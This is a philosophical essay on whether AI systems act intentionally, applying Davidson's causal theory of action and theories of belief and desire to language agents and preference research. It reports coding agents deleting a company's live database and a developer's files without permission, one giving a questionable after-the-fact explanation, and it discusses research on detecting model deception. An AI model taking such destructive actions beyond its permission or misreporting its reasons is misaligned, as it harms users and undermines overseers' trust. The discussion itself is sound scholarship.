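# Agency in artificial systems: philosophical accounts of what it takes for a machine to act

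## What does it mean to act, and how does the standard theory explain it?

Agency is the capacity to act, rather than merely have things happen in or to one. Someone who raises her arm to hail a taxi acts, but she doesn't act if her arm goes up because somebody tickles her in her sleep. Philosophers of action try to explain what makes the first case an action. They have developed their answers mostly for humans, with occasional attention to animals such as cats and bees. The question now comes up for computers too, because companies sell programs they call "agents", which write code, run it and change other people's records with little supervision.

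One such program made the news in April 2026. PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental firms, had given a routine job to Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent hit a mismatch between login credentials and sent a single command to the company's cloud provider, Railway. The command erased the live database and its backups in nine seconds, according to *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026). When the founder, Jer Crane, asked the agent to explain itself, it wrote "you never asked me to delete anything" and said it had been trying to fix the mismatch. It also said it had guessed that the command would affect only "staging", the company's test environment (Jacobs, *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*).

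Nearly all of this rests on Crane's own account (he later said he had the data back), and the reports don't fully agree. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) says the agent misread an instruction to clean up unused resources, which is hard to reconcile with the agent's statement that nobody had asked for a deletion. Crane wrote that the agent chose to make the deletion entirely on its own initiative. A database can also be lost when a disk fails, but nobody thinks the disk acted. To decide whether Crane's claim is literally true, we need to know what would make the deletion the agent's action rather than just another event in a machine.

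### What computer scientists call an agent

In computer science it takes very little to be an agent. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a standard textbook, defines an agent as anything one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on that environment through actuators, the parts that change something outside. A thermostat meets this definition, and so does the PocketOS software, which takes in text (error messages, file contents) and sends out commands. But "acting" here only means having an effect that depends on the input, which leaves open nearly all the philosophical questions about action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Action* makes finer distinctions. A fire is active when it burns a log, but ants building a nest act in a sense in which the fire does not. A long tradition going back to Plato and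 Aristotle treats a person knitting a sweater as different in kind from both.

One basic kind of machine in this dispute is trained by reinforcement learning. The system produces outputs, receives a numerical reward for some of them, and changes so that the outputs that lead to the most reward over time become more likely. Engineers have used this method to build programs that play Go, and they now also use it on language models.

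A large language model is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. It writes by repeating that prediction, adding a word or part of a word each time. Further training teaches the model, which at first only continues text, to answer questions and follow instructions.

A language agent is such a model run in a loop with tools and memory, so it can carry out a task over many steps. The surrounding software reads what the model writes, executes any commands it finds, and returns the results to the model as more text. The PocketOS system was a language agent, and the step that caused the damage was a piece of text that the software passed on to Railway.

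### The standard conception

Philosophers usually use "agency" to mean intentional action, which is doing something on purpose, typically for a reason. Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957) and Donald Davidson's essays from 1963 onward gave this usage its modern form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Agency* calls the standard conception. This conception consists of two claims.

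One claim of the standard view is that intentional action is more basic than action. Suppose you come home and turn on the light, and this alerts a burglar. You did not alert him on purpose, since you had no idea he was there. Alerting him is still something you did, because you turned on the light on purpose. Anscombe and Davidson thought there was a single event here, intentional under the description "turning on the light" and unintentional under the description "alerting the burglar". Alvin Goldman counted two actions, one of which generates the other. On both accounts, the unintended action depends on the intended one.

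The PocketOS case has the same structure. If the agent's explanation is right, the command was intentional under the description "deleting a volume" (a unit of storage) and unintentional under the description "wiping out a company's bookings". On the standard conception, only something that does some things on purpose can do anything by accident. Saying that the agent deleted the live database by accident therefore still implies that it does some things intentionally, though people may prefer this wording because it seems to claim less.

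Failed attempts are a problem for this view. Ferrero, in *Intention*, points out that nobody can have intentionally done something they did not do. So if the deletion did not fix the credential mismatch, "fixing the mismatch" cannot be a description under which the deletion was intentional. Ferrero suggests that Davidson could appeal instead to whatever the person does without doing it by means of something else, which is usually a bodily movement. If the switch is stuck, you have still moved your finger. A language agent makes no bodily movements, so the nearest equivalent is its output of text, and one could argue about whether its part ends with writing the command or with the command's arrival at Railway.

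The other claim ties acting intentionally to acting for a reason. Anscombe illustrated this by asking "Why?" about a man who is moving his arms up and down. The first answer is that he is operating a pump. Asked why he is doing that, the answer is that he is pumping water into a house. The water is poisoned, and he wants the people in the house dead because he thinks their deaths will bring world peace. Each answer gives a description under which he acts intentionally, and the answers run from means to ends. If he had said he wasn't aware of doing one of these things, he would not have been doing it intentionally.

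Crane put more or less this question to the agent, and the answers had the right form, down to an admission of ignorance in the right place. Anscombe also thought, though, that people know what they are doing without observing themselves. You have to look at the board to find out what someone else is writing on it, but not to find out what you are writing. A language agent that answers questions afterwards has the record of the session to go on, and an outsider with the same record could probably have written much the same confession. So the confession is weak evidence that any such reason was at work when the command went out. (Davidson asked for less self-knowledge than Anscombe did. In his example, a man writing through ten carbon copies may be making all ten intentionally without knowing that he is succeeding, so long as he knows what he is doing under some description.)

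### Davidson's causal theory

Most philosophers still start from Davidson's account of acting for a reason, published in 1963 and reprinted as the first chapter of *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson 2001). On this account, someone who acts for a reason has a "pro attitude" toward actions of a certain kind and believes that what he is doing is of that kind. Pro attitudes include desires, urges, a sense of duty, and anything else that inclines a person toward acting. A person can have a pro attitude toward an action without thinking it wise. Davidson imagines a man with a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint who never believes it would be worth doing. He calls the attitude and the belief together the primary reason.

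One can lay out a primary reason as a practical syllogism, a form of argument that goes back to Aristotle. Here is one for the PocketOS command, taking the agent's explanation at face value:

- Any action of mine that removes the credential mismatch has something to be said for it.
- Deleting this volume will remove the credential mismatch.
- So deleting this volume has something to be said for it.

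The pro attitude supplies the first premise of the syllogism, and the belief supplies the second. The conclusion is only that the action is desirable in one respect, which leaves open whether it was worth doing, all things considered. As Ferrero explains, Davidson meant the syllogism to analyze what a reason is, not to record anyone's thinking. Aristotle had meant more by it, since in his example a man thinks that walks are good after lunch and that he has had lunch, and the conclusion is his taking a walk.

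A reason can make sense of an action without being the reason why the agent did it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Larry goes to Gus the barber. He wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. He would also like a bottle of cream soda and believes Gus sells it. Either desire, with its matching belief, would make sense of the trip, but suppose he went for the haircut. According to Davidson, this is true because the desire for a haircut, with its matching belief, caused him to go and the desire for soda did not. The standard theory, also called the causal theory of action, adds this causal claim to the standard conception. On this theory, an action is intentional if the agent's beliefs, desires or intentions cause it in the right way.

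Philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein had denied that reasons could be causes. A. I. Melden argued that a cause must be logically independent of its effect, and that an intention isn't independent of the action, since you can't intentionally signal a turn without meaning to signal one. The argument fails because something can be defined by its cause. A sunburn, for example, is by definition a burn caused by the sun.

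Guido Löhrer and Scott Sehon raise a newer objection that is harder to dismiss. They think one can identify the real reason for an action without mental causes, by asking what the person would have done in other circumstances. Suppose Mary would still have eaten her asparagus if it had been tasteless, but not if it had been unhealthy. Then she eats it because it is healthy, not because it is delicious. A causal theorist will ask what makes these claims about what Mary would have done true, if not a cause. Löhrer and Sehon answer that it is the purposive structure of the action itself. With machines, at least, an engineer could run the test by repeating the session from a saved copy of the system, without the credential mismatch, and seeing whether the deletion still happens. Even if it doesn't, that would show only that the mismatch made a difference, not that it did so through a belief and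 a desire.

### Why intentions are something extra

In 1963 Davidson thought that beliefs and pro attitudes were enough to explain action. He held that mentioning the intention with which someone acted was just a way of giving the primary reason, and that there was no separate state of intending. He later took this back, and he admits in his introduction that he had expected intending to be simple but found it the hardest notion of all. His revised view identified an intention with an unconditional judgment that the action is desirable.

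Michael Bratman, beginning with a 1987 book, argued that this still leaves out what intentions do. Wanting clean teeth and believing that this takes a dentist is not enough to get someone to the dentist, because people have dozens of such pairs of desires and beliefs at any moment and act on few of them. Someone with one vacation a year might find Daytona Beach and Poughkeepsie equally desirable. She can settle on Daytona Beach without judging it better, stop deliberating, and plan how long to stay, which hotel to use and how to get there. Her intention is only useful for this planning if it resists reconsideration and leads her to form intentions about the means. Desires don't have to meet these requirements. She can rationally want to go to both places, but it is irrational to intend to go to Daytona Beach and never do anything about getting there.

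Sergio Tenenbaum thinks the extra state is superfluous, because the norms that govern any action already under way also govern carrying out a plan. Even if he is right, Bratman describes a real feature of how people act over time, and we can look for that feature in a machine. Many language agents write a list of steps and come back to it later. Whether such a list is anything like an intention depends partly on whether the agent treats what it has decided as settled or reconsiders everything when the next message arrives.

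### Deviant causal chains

Defenders of the standard theory have had the most trouble with its requirement that mental states cause the action "in the right way". Davidson himself gave the best-known example of the problem. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to escape the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his hold would rid him of both. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands loosen. His belief and desire caused the movement and make sense of it, but he did not let go on purpose, or perform any action at all.

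In other cases the person does act but gets the intended result by a fluke. In Davidson's example, a man shoots at his victim and misses by a mile, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The man shot intentionally, but few people would say that he killed intentionally.

Suppose, as a machine counterpart to the climber, that a language agent is working on a credential problem. It writes in its notes that deleting a certain volume would solve the problem, adds the exact command, and writes that it must first ask the user. A badly written monitoring script scans the notes, treats the command as an instruction and runs it. If the notes express a goal and a belief, then these make sense of the deletion and also caused it. But deleting the volume was not something the agent did, just as letting go of the rope was not something the climber did.

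Most proposed repairs concern the route from the mental state to the movement. Alfred Mele requires the intention to be the proximate cause, with no attack of nerves in between. Christopher Peacocke, John Bishop and others require sensitivity. For example, a climber who was really letting go would move his hands differently if the rope turned out to be sticky. Harry Frankfurt thought that what matters is whether the agent guides the movement as it happens, so it is a mistake to look only at what comes before it. The monitoring script fails these tests because it would have run the command whatever the agent wrote next. To handle the case of the pigs, Mele and Paul Moser add that the result must come about roughly as the agent planned.

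There is no agreed solution, and some philosophers expect that there never will be. Davidson himself despaired of finding one. He does not seem to have thought that this refuted his view because, as Ferrero explains, he never believed that purely causal terms could capture what is fundamentally a matter of rationality. We can usually tell that a person has acted without having a definition of action, but whether a machine has acted is the question in dispute, so the lack of a definition matters more for machines.

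### Where is the agent in all this?

Other philosophers think that the standard theory leaves out the agent. For Carl Ginet, Timothy O'Connor and E. J. Lowe, agency is a power to initiate, so an agent can start something spontaneously, for no reason and without any prior intention. Reasons at most influence how the agent uses this power. Some who take this view hold that the agent, a lasting thing rather than an event, directly causes the action. An example in *Intentional agency* (O'Brien, 2019) helps explain the view's appeal. A computer has belief-like and desire-like states, and a certain desire has an 80% chance of being suppressed and a 20% chance of driving the machine's behaviour. Neither the designer nor the surroundings directly determine which it will be. Even so, it isn't clear that the computer itself controls anything, rather than just being where these processes happen. Davidson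 objected to agent causation that if the agent's causing of an action is itself an action, it needs explaining too, and if it isn't, the theory explains agency by something more obscure. Defenders of the standard theory add that the computer's inner life in such examples is too simple, and that richer states which guided the behaviour as it unfolded would remove some of the worry.

Frankfurt and David Velleman raised a different problem, about motives that a person does not stand behind. Frankfurt thought that persons differ from other agents in having desires about their desires. An addict may want the drug and also want that desire not to move her. When she does want a desire to move her, she identifies with it. Velleman objected that a person can disown any of the ordinary attitudes that cause her behaviour, so these attitudes never add up to her own participation, and the standard theory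 describes at best a defective sort of action. He concluded that the agent's part must be played by an attitude nobody could disown, and he proposed the desire to act in accordance with reasons. Bratman gave a similar role to a person's standing policies about which of her desires to count as reasons. Jennifer Hornsby's *Agency and Alienation* rejects both the standard theory and the search for an agent among the workings of the mind. Mele's reply is more conservative. He points out that desires don't deliberate or decide, so no desire could be the agent, and that someone who acts on a motive she disowns still takes part in the action, though badly. Mele seems right that the theory is meant to explain doing something on purpose, and Frankfurt himself allowed that some agents are not persons. If a language agent identifies with none of its motives, that counts against its being a person but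 leaves open whether it acts.

### Two senses of "intentional"

The word "intentional" has two meanings that are easily confused. An intentional action is one done on purpose. In the philosophy of mind, an intentional state is a state that is about something, as the belief that the bank is shut is about the bank. Such beliefs are intentional even though people seldom form them on purpose. O'Brien uses both meanings in her account of intentional agents, which says that they produce purposeful behaviour and that states about things beyond themselves help to generate and guide it. The standard theory also combines the two meanings, because the beliefs and desires it cites as causes of action are states about something.

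Neither meaning settles whether an agent must have phenomenal consciousness (subjective experience). Some philosophers also think the theory starts in the wrong place. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, objects that starting from human intentional action makes it hard to give a positive account of simpler forms of agency, and some accounts of those simpler forms don't appeal to mental states at all.

A state that is about something can be wrong about it. In September 2026, TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported a developer's claim that the coding agent Claude Code had deleted 48,218 of his files in 103 seconds. The claim came from a Reddit post that has since disappeared. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent was rebuilding a testing environment and treated junctions, which are pointers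 to folders elsewhere, as ordinary folders. It followed them into the live files and deleted those.

It is natural to say that the agent thought they were ordinary folders. If that is literally true, the system contained a mental representation, an inner state that stands for some object or state of affairs and can be accurate or inaccurate. This one was inaccurate, but it could still be part of the standard theory's explanation of the deletion. If "thought" is only a manner of speaking, a program ran a delete command through a link, as far simpler programs can, and on the standard theory it did not act.

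## Do AI systems have the beliefs and desires that the standard theory requires?

Whether the coding agent believed those junctions were ordinary folders depends on what a belief is, and philosophers of mind disagree about that. Some programs have components labelled "beliefs". They are a good place to start because they show that calling something a belief does little to settle whether it is one.

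### Software with a belief store

In the 1990s the computer scientists Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff drew on Bratman's work on planning to develop belief-desire-intention (BDI) software. A BDI program keeps separate stores of data for how things are ("beliefs"), the outcomes it should bring about ("desires"), and the plans it has adopted ("intentions"). On each pass through a loop, it reads new events, updates the belief store, adopts a suitable plan from its library, carries out the next step, and drops any plan that is finished or has become impossible. Rao and Georgeff described a system for sequencing arrivals at Sydney airport in which each incoming aircraft had its own BDI program. The belief store held data such as wind speeds, the goal was to land at an assigned time, and the adopted plan was a flight path.

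Bratman argued that intentions resist reconsideration, and designers can choose how strongly a program resists it. A "blindly committed" program keeps a plan until it registers success. A "single-minded" program also drops the plan if it registers that success is impossible, and an "open-minded" program will also drop it if it no longer has the goal.

The case for calling the entry about the wind a belief has to rest on what the entry does, because its label is no evidence. In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott complained about programmers who name a routine UNDERSTAND and then credit the program with understanding. He suggested naming it G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone is still impressed. A BDI program would likewise run exactly the same if its belief store were labelled G0034. The entry changes when the wind readings change, combines with the goal to select a flight path, and,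 if it is wrong, produces a corresponding error in the path. But Rao and Georgeff restricted the store to simple statements about the current state of the world, with no "or" and no "if". A controller who believes that a runway is closed expects no landings there, may wonder why it is closed, and changes her mind if she sees a plane touch down, whereas the program does such things only to the extent that somebody wrote rules for them.

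### What would count as a belief or a desire

Representationalists hold that believing the runway is closed means having a mental representation with that content, which plays the right part in causing behaviour. Desires are also representations, but they play a different part. To find out whether a machine believes something, a representationalist would look inside it for a representation with that content and test whether altering the representation changes the machine's behaviour.

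Dispositionalists look at patterns of behaviour instead. On Robert Stalnaker's version, you desire something if you are disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about, supposing your beliefs were true. You believe something if you are disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy your desires, supposing that it and your other beliefs were true. Each definition mentions the other attitude, so one has to work out a system's beliefs and desires together, from what it does over a wide range of circumstances. (Dennett's intentional stance is a close relative.)

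Functionalists hold that a belief is any state that is produced by perception and inference and combines with desires to produce action, whatever the state is made of. They disagree about where a detailed description of this role should come from. David Lewis took it from everyday platitudes about the mind. Psychofunctionalists take it from the best scientific theory of human cognition, so a machine that works very differently from a brain might not have beliefs by their standard, however sensibly it behaved.

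The standard theory requires beliefs and desires to cause actions, which is a problem for purely dispositional views of these states. If a desire for coffee is just a disposition to do things that get coffee, then citing it as the cause of a trip to the kitchen seems uninformative, like saying that a sleeping pill works by its power to make people sleepy. A dispositionalist can reply that the disposition has some basis inside the system, and that this basis causes the action. That seems right, but it means that behavioural evidence alone could show that a machine has beliefs, while showing that they cause what it does would require looking inside it.

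### The case for language agents

Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini have made the fullest case that existing systems qualify. In *AI Wellbeing* (2025), they argue that language agents have beliefs and desires on nearly every leading theory, and they use this claim as a premise in an argument about wellbeing.

Their main example is a set of simulated villagers that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each villager starts with a paragraph describing its occupation, relationships and goals. The program writes down what the villager observes, in English sentences, in a file called the memory stream. Since the file gets long, a language model (GPT-3.5) scores the memories for importance and helps pick out the relevant ones. The program also prompts the model to draw general conclusions from recent memories and stores them in the same file. Each day the model writes a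 plan based on the retrieved sentences, which it can revise as things happen.

For Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, the best candidate for believing that P is having a sentence in the memory stream that means that P, and the best candidate for desiring that P is having the sentence "You desire that P" there. One villager's backstory gave her the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The goal went into the planning step along with her memories, and she invited people and asked what activities they would like. A dispositionalist will see this as the kind of behavior that a desire for a party should produce. A functionalist of Lewis's kind should agree, because the designers built the files to work as beliefs and desires do in everyday psychology. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini concede that a psychofunctionalist may disagree, as may someone who thinks that beliefs or desires have to involve feeling.

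On Jerry Fodor's version of representationalism, a psychological theory posits beliefs and desires if and only if the states it posits meet three conditions.

- The states are semantically evaluable, which means that they can be true or false, or satisfied or unsatisfied. English sentences can be.
- The states have causal powers. Delete the sentence about the party and presumably there is no party.
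- The generalisations of everyday psychology are largely true of the states. For example, someone who wants something, and believes that a certain action will get it, tends to perform that action.

The first condition is open to doubt. The sentences on a shopping list are also evaluable and also affect what people do, but the list has no desire for milk. Its sentences mean something because people read them. A defender can answer that in the simulated village the language model reads the file, so the reading happens inside the system. Andy Clark and David Chalmers made a similar point in 1998 about Otto, an imaginary man with Alzheimer's disease, arguing that his notebook holds some of his beliefs because he relies on it as automatically as other people rely on memory. But Otto understands what he reads. If the language model understands nothing, it's hard to see how the sentences mean anything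 to the villager. If it does understand them, it probably already has something like beliefs, and these don't originate in the memory stream.

The third condition is an empirical matter, and the evidence from the village is mixed. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini write that the host met every resident and invited them. In Park and colleagues' own account, she invited twelve villagers and five came. Three others explained that they were busy, and four had expressed interest in the party but never planned to go. These absences may count against the generalisation about wanting and doing, or they may resemble how people behave.

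Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also consider a novelist who works out what each of her characters would do, given the character's beliefs and desires. The characters seem to have states that play the right roles, yet nobody thinks they believe anything. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini respond by comparing them to a marionette, which has no beliefs, however complex its movements, because the explanation of each movement depends on the puppeteer's mental states about that movement. But Park's program asked the language model what a named villager would do next, which is roughly what the novelist asks herself. If the model has mental states about the villager, then by their own test she is a marionette and has no beliefs. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that a language model outside such an architecture has desires stable enough to make it an agent, but they say less about whether it has beliefs.

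### Does the language model itself believe anything?

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann examined some researchers' claim that they could read a model's beliefs from its activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it processes text. Those researchers used a probe, a small classifier that sorts statements into true and false based on the activations. One method trained the probe on statements labelled true or false, but Levinstein and Herrmann found that such probes generalised badly to negated statements of the same sort. A probe that had found what the model takes to be true should work equally well on sentences with and without "not".

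The other method, which used no labels, searched the activations for any feature that behaved like a probability, meaning that a statement and its negation received values adding up to one. Levinstein and Herrmann objected that too many features fit this description. A feature that tracks "most people on the internet would agree with this" behaves about the same way as one that tracks "this is true", so the probe may have found the wrong one even if its values are consistent.

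Levinstein and Herrmann did not conclude that language models lack beliefs. They rejected the common argument that a model trained only to predict the next word has no need to track the truth. They replied that natural selection favors only reproduction, yet animals evolved to track the truth about some things because it helped them reproduce. Tracking the truth may likewise help a model predict text, since much of it describes the world, and mostly correctly. Whether a given model does this is then a question for experiments. I think their reply is right, though it shows only that models could have beliefs.

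In a later paper Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four standards for calling an inner state a belief: it should be accurate, cohere with the model's other such states, and work the same way across subjects, and the model should use it. The fourth matters most for the standard theory. A probe can show that information is present in a network, but showing that the information affects the output requires changing the inner state and checking whether the output changes.

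### Evidence of coherent preferences

Desires are harder to test than beliefs, since there is no list of correct answers to compare them with, but one can check whether a model's choices are consistent. For *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They gave 23 language models two outcomes at a time and told them to reply "A" or "B" to indicate which they would prefer. There are 124,750 possible pairs, so the researchers used an algorithm to pick the informative ones. They usually asked each question ten times and swapped the order of the options.

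They then tried to explain all of a model's choices by giving each outcome a utility, a number for how much the model values it. Because the same question can get different answers, they treated the utility of an outcome x as a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability that the model prefers x to y is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. If two means are 2 apart and both variances are 1, for example, the model should pick the better outcome about 92% of the time. If one set of numbers predicts choices that played no part in the fitting, the preferences are coherent.

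The fit improved as models got larger. Their preferences also became more transitive, meaning that a model that preferred x to y and y to z was more likely to prefer x to z. A model that chose at random would produce a cycle, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x, in a quarter of all triples, because two of the eight possible sets of choices among three options are cycles. Mazeika and colleagues found cycles in fewer than 1% of triples for the largest models. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60% of the time. Probes could partly predict the utilities from the models' activations. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense".

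The numbers are impressive, but I doubt they are strong evidence that the models have preferences. A random triple might contain a kayak, an asteroid and a fall in global poverty, and a system that has learned from text how people typically rank such things would avoid cycles even if it had no preferences of its own. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of different models become more similar as the models get larger, and they suspect that overlapping training data is the cause.

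### Evidence that the preferences move

One finding that drew particular attention was that GPT-4o's choices implied it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) suspected that this result arose because the model had to pick a side. They had GPT-4o compare every pair among eleven countries, using a four-point scale with no middle option and a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle. GPT-4o again favoured some countries on the four-point scale, but on the five-point scale it chose "no preference" for every pair.

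They also gave five leading models 180 questions from international opinion surveys and changed only the presentation. The answer options began with either "very important" or "not at all important", and the model had to reply with either a number or the words. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the countries in the survey. In a hiring task, asking the models to give reasons first shifted their ratings of cover letters on three of six cultural dimensions. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) also lists studies in which models' choices depended on the order of the options, the persona given to the model, or how the researchers presented the task.

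Mazeika and colleagues had anticipated some of this. They found that the utilities of GPT-4o and of its smaller version each stayed highly correlated when they translated the questions into six other languages, added typos or relabelled the options. The two sets of results are compatible, because averages over many samples can be stable while single answers vary. But an action is more like a single answer than an average. If the PocketOS agent would have deleted the database under one phrasing of the task and asked for permission under another, a stable average tells us little about what it wanted when it acted.

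Order effects are a good test case for whether AI systems have desires. When GPT-4o was offered $3,000 or a car, it picked whichever was option A. Mazeika and colleagues read this as indifference, because regardless of order the model took the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Their estimates of the model's utilities also predicted its other choices better when they treated "always A" as a tie. This is decent evidence that the habit shows up where the options are close in value. But the results would look the same if the model had a weak preference and a stronger habit of saying "A", and on the standard theory such a habit isn't a reason for acting.

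The result about countries is even harder to interpret. Somebody who refuses to rank lives by nationality may still lean one way if forced to choose, and we would probably call that a bias, not something she wants. GPT-4o's lean appears in both orders, so it is a real disposition, but so is its choice of "no preference". A dispositionalist would have to decide which of the two better predicts what the model would do if lives depended on it, and neither questionnaire gave the model a chance to act.

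### Choices that the model has to carry out

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, tried to fix this by making models do the task they chose. They tested 20 models from ten providers. In one experiment, models chose between a short and a long version of the same job, which was either tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, or creative, such as writing crossword clues. For outputs of the same length, models were usually more likely to choose the short version of a tedious job than of a creative one, and this difference was larger in more capable models.

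In another experiment the models chose which of two questions to answer, over 900 pairs. They tended to choose questions that asked them to explain concepts, and to avoid those that called for ethical judgments or an unwelcome honest answer. The gap between a model's most and least preferred kinds of question was usually large enough that it would choose the most preferred 97% of the time. Cyclic preferences were again rarer in more capable models. Several models had a strong tendency to pick the first option or the second, which Wang and colleagues corrected for statistically.

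Wang and colleagues define a preference as a stable disposition to choose, so on a dispositional theory of desire they have found something close to desires. It's less clear that making a model carry out the task it chooses raises the stakes. Economists make people live with their choices because people care about the consequences, but whether a model cares how long it spends sorting words is the question at issue. The models' top choice was "leisure", by which Wang and colleagues mean questions reverse-engineered from what the models write when they can write anything. A model may pick those questions because their answers are the text it was most likely to produce anyway. That is a disposition, but calling it a wish for leisure goes well beyond the data.

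The standard theory explains an action by a belief and a desire together, and most of these experiments measure only one of the two. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* They gave models the details of a patient and asked how likely a certain illness was. Separately, they asked the models to classify the patient as ill or not ill, or to defer. From many such cases they worked out how much weight a model must be giving to a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral for its decisions to make sense given its probabilities. If deferral is not an option, for example, a doctor who thinks a missed illness is nine times as bad as a false alarm should diagnose illness whenever its probability is above 10%, because at 10% the expected harms of the two diagnoses are equal.

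The tests covered four medical problems and used GPT-5 (at two reasoning settings), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Yamin and colleagues report a substantial but imperfect match between the models' decisions and those that their probabilities and inferred costs would recommend. Some match is guaranteed because the researchers chose the costs to fit the decisions, but a couple of cost ratios can't fit every possible set of decisions. All the models had trouble stating the costs they were using and adopting different ones on request. People are often bad at stating their costs too, but the models' difficulty in doing so is another reason to discount explanations that an agent gives afterwards, like the PocketOS confession.

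Other results give less support to the idea of machine desires. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson (2025) offered eight models trade-offs involving things an AI system might be expected to care about, such as losing computing power, being shut down or having free time. Of 48 combinations of model and trade-off, only 5 showed meaningful coherence, and 26 showed no detectable trade-off. So models seem more coherent about things that people have written about at length than about their own supposed interests, which is roughly what we should expect if the coherence comes from that writing.

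### Why goals are hard to attribute

Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind ran into the same problem when they wanted to test tools for detecting deception, which requires clear examples of a model deceiving someone. To deceive is to try to cause a false belief in pursuit of some goal, so labelling the examples requires knowing what the model believes and wants. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), they argue that we currently can't do this with enough confidence.

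Smith and colleagues compare language models with animals. If you know two out of an animal's beliefs, desires and actions, you can often work out the third. A dog that creeps towards an unguarded sandwich wants food, as dogs do, so it probably believes that nobody is watching. We don't know which basic drives to assume in a language model, if it has any, so we have to infer both its beliefs and its desires from its actions. In a plain conversation, its only actions are the things it says. If a person says a safe is empty and then tries to open it, her action shows that she doesn't believe what she said. When a chatbot contradicts itself, we have only its two statements, and nothing shows which one it believes. Smith and colleagues suggest that agents with tools may be easier to study because they do more than produce statements. The PocketOS agent is an example of an agent that took such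 actions.

The biggest difficulty is that changing the prompt can change what the model seems to believe. Smith and colleagues wrote instructions telling Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model. Under ordinary questioning Gemini kept saying that it was Qwen, and only strong evidence or something close to a trick changed its answer. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have this effect. They also used prompts from an honesty benchmark, one of which casts the model as a secret agent who has to hide a security breach from the President. When they then told Gemini that it could stop role-playing and asked it about itself, it almost always dropped the part. Gemini may therefore have been honestly mistaken when it said it was Qwen and only playing a part when it lied as the secret agent, but we can't tell this from the statements alone.

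### Model, instance or character?

If Gemini can sincerely take itself to be Qwen in one conversation but identify itself correctly in thousands of others, it's odd to ask what Gemini believes. The experiments on preferences mostly don't address this problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the economic theory behind such tests assumes a single agent makes all the choices.

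That presumption may be false. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that models make choices no single ranking can explain, and that a mixture of several rankings often predicts new choices better than one ranking does. A mixture can produce cycles even if every ranking in it is coherent. Suppose a model answers a third of the time from the ranking x, y, z, a third from y, z, x and a third from z, x, y. It will then choose x over y, y over z, and z over x, each two times out of three. The paper compares a model to a parliament, which can have inconsistent preferences even if each member's preferences are consistent.

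Jacob Andreas's *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) offered an early explanation of where such rankings might come from. Models learn from text by many authors, who believe and want different things, so training on all of it does not push a model toward one set of beliefs. But inferring what a particular document's author believes and wants helps a model continue that document well. Andreas argued that models sometimes form rough representations of these beliefs and desires, and that the representations help cause the text that follows, much as a person's beliefs help cause what she says. So beliefs may help produce the output even if the model as a whole holds none of them.

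Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds (2023) described chatbots as playing a role. In their example, a user asks a chatbot to think of an object for a game of twenty questions, and the chatbot answers the questions and then reveals the object. If the user regenerates the last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits all the earlier answers equally well. A person who played like this would be cheating, because she is supposed to have had an object in mind. The chatbot seems never to have settled on one, though it talked as if it had. Settling on something and sticking to it is close to what Bratman meant by an intention, so the example counts against taking a model's talk of its plans at face value. The example is weaker evidence against a language agent that writes its plan to a file and reads it back.

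*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) defines a character as a set of scores for behavioural tendencies, which a model plays consistently if the scores vary little. Intentions are among the traits. A model intends an outcome if it changes its response once the outcome is guaranteed. Suppose you report a heart attack and the model tells you to call an ambulance. It intended that you call one if it says something else when you add that an ambulance is on its way. This is close to Löhrer and Sehon's test for the real reason behind an action. On multiple-choice questions about being helpful, the largest models came close to perfect scores. But the definition covers only inputs and outputs, so it cannot show that an inner intention caused the response, which the standard theory requires. Ward and colleagues also found that traits like truthfulness stay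 stable through a conversation in some settings but depend on what the model has already said in others.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), David Chalmers considers what a user is talking to. The model is a poor candidate because it is a fixed set of numbers used in a huge number of conversations at once, and it may be producing arguments for opposite sides in two of them. A particular computer is also a poor candidate, because one chip can serve many users and a company may compute successive replies on different machines. Chalmers prefers something tied to a single conversation and held together by the accumulated record. He uses the terms "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" to leave open whether these are real beliefs and desires.

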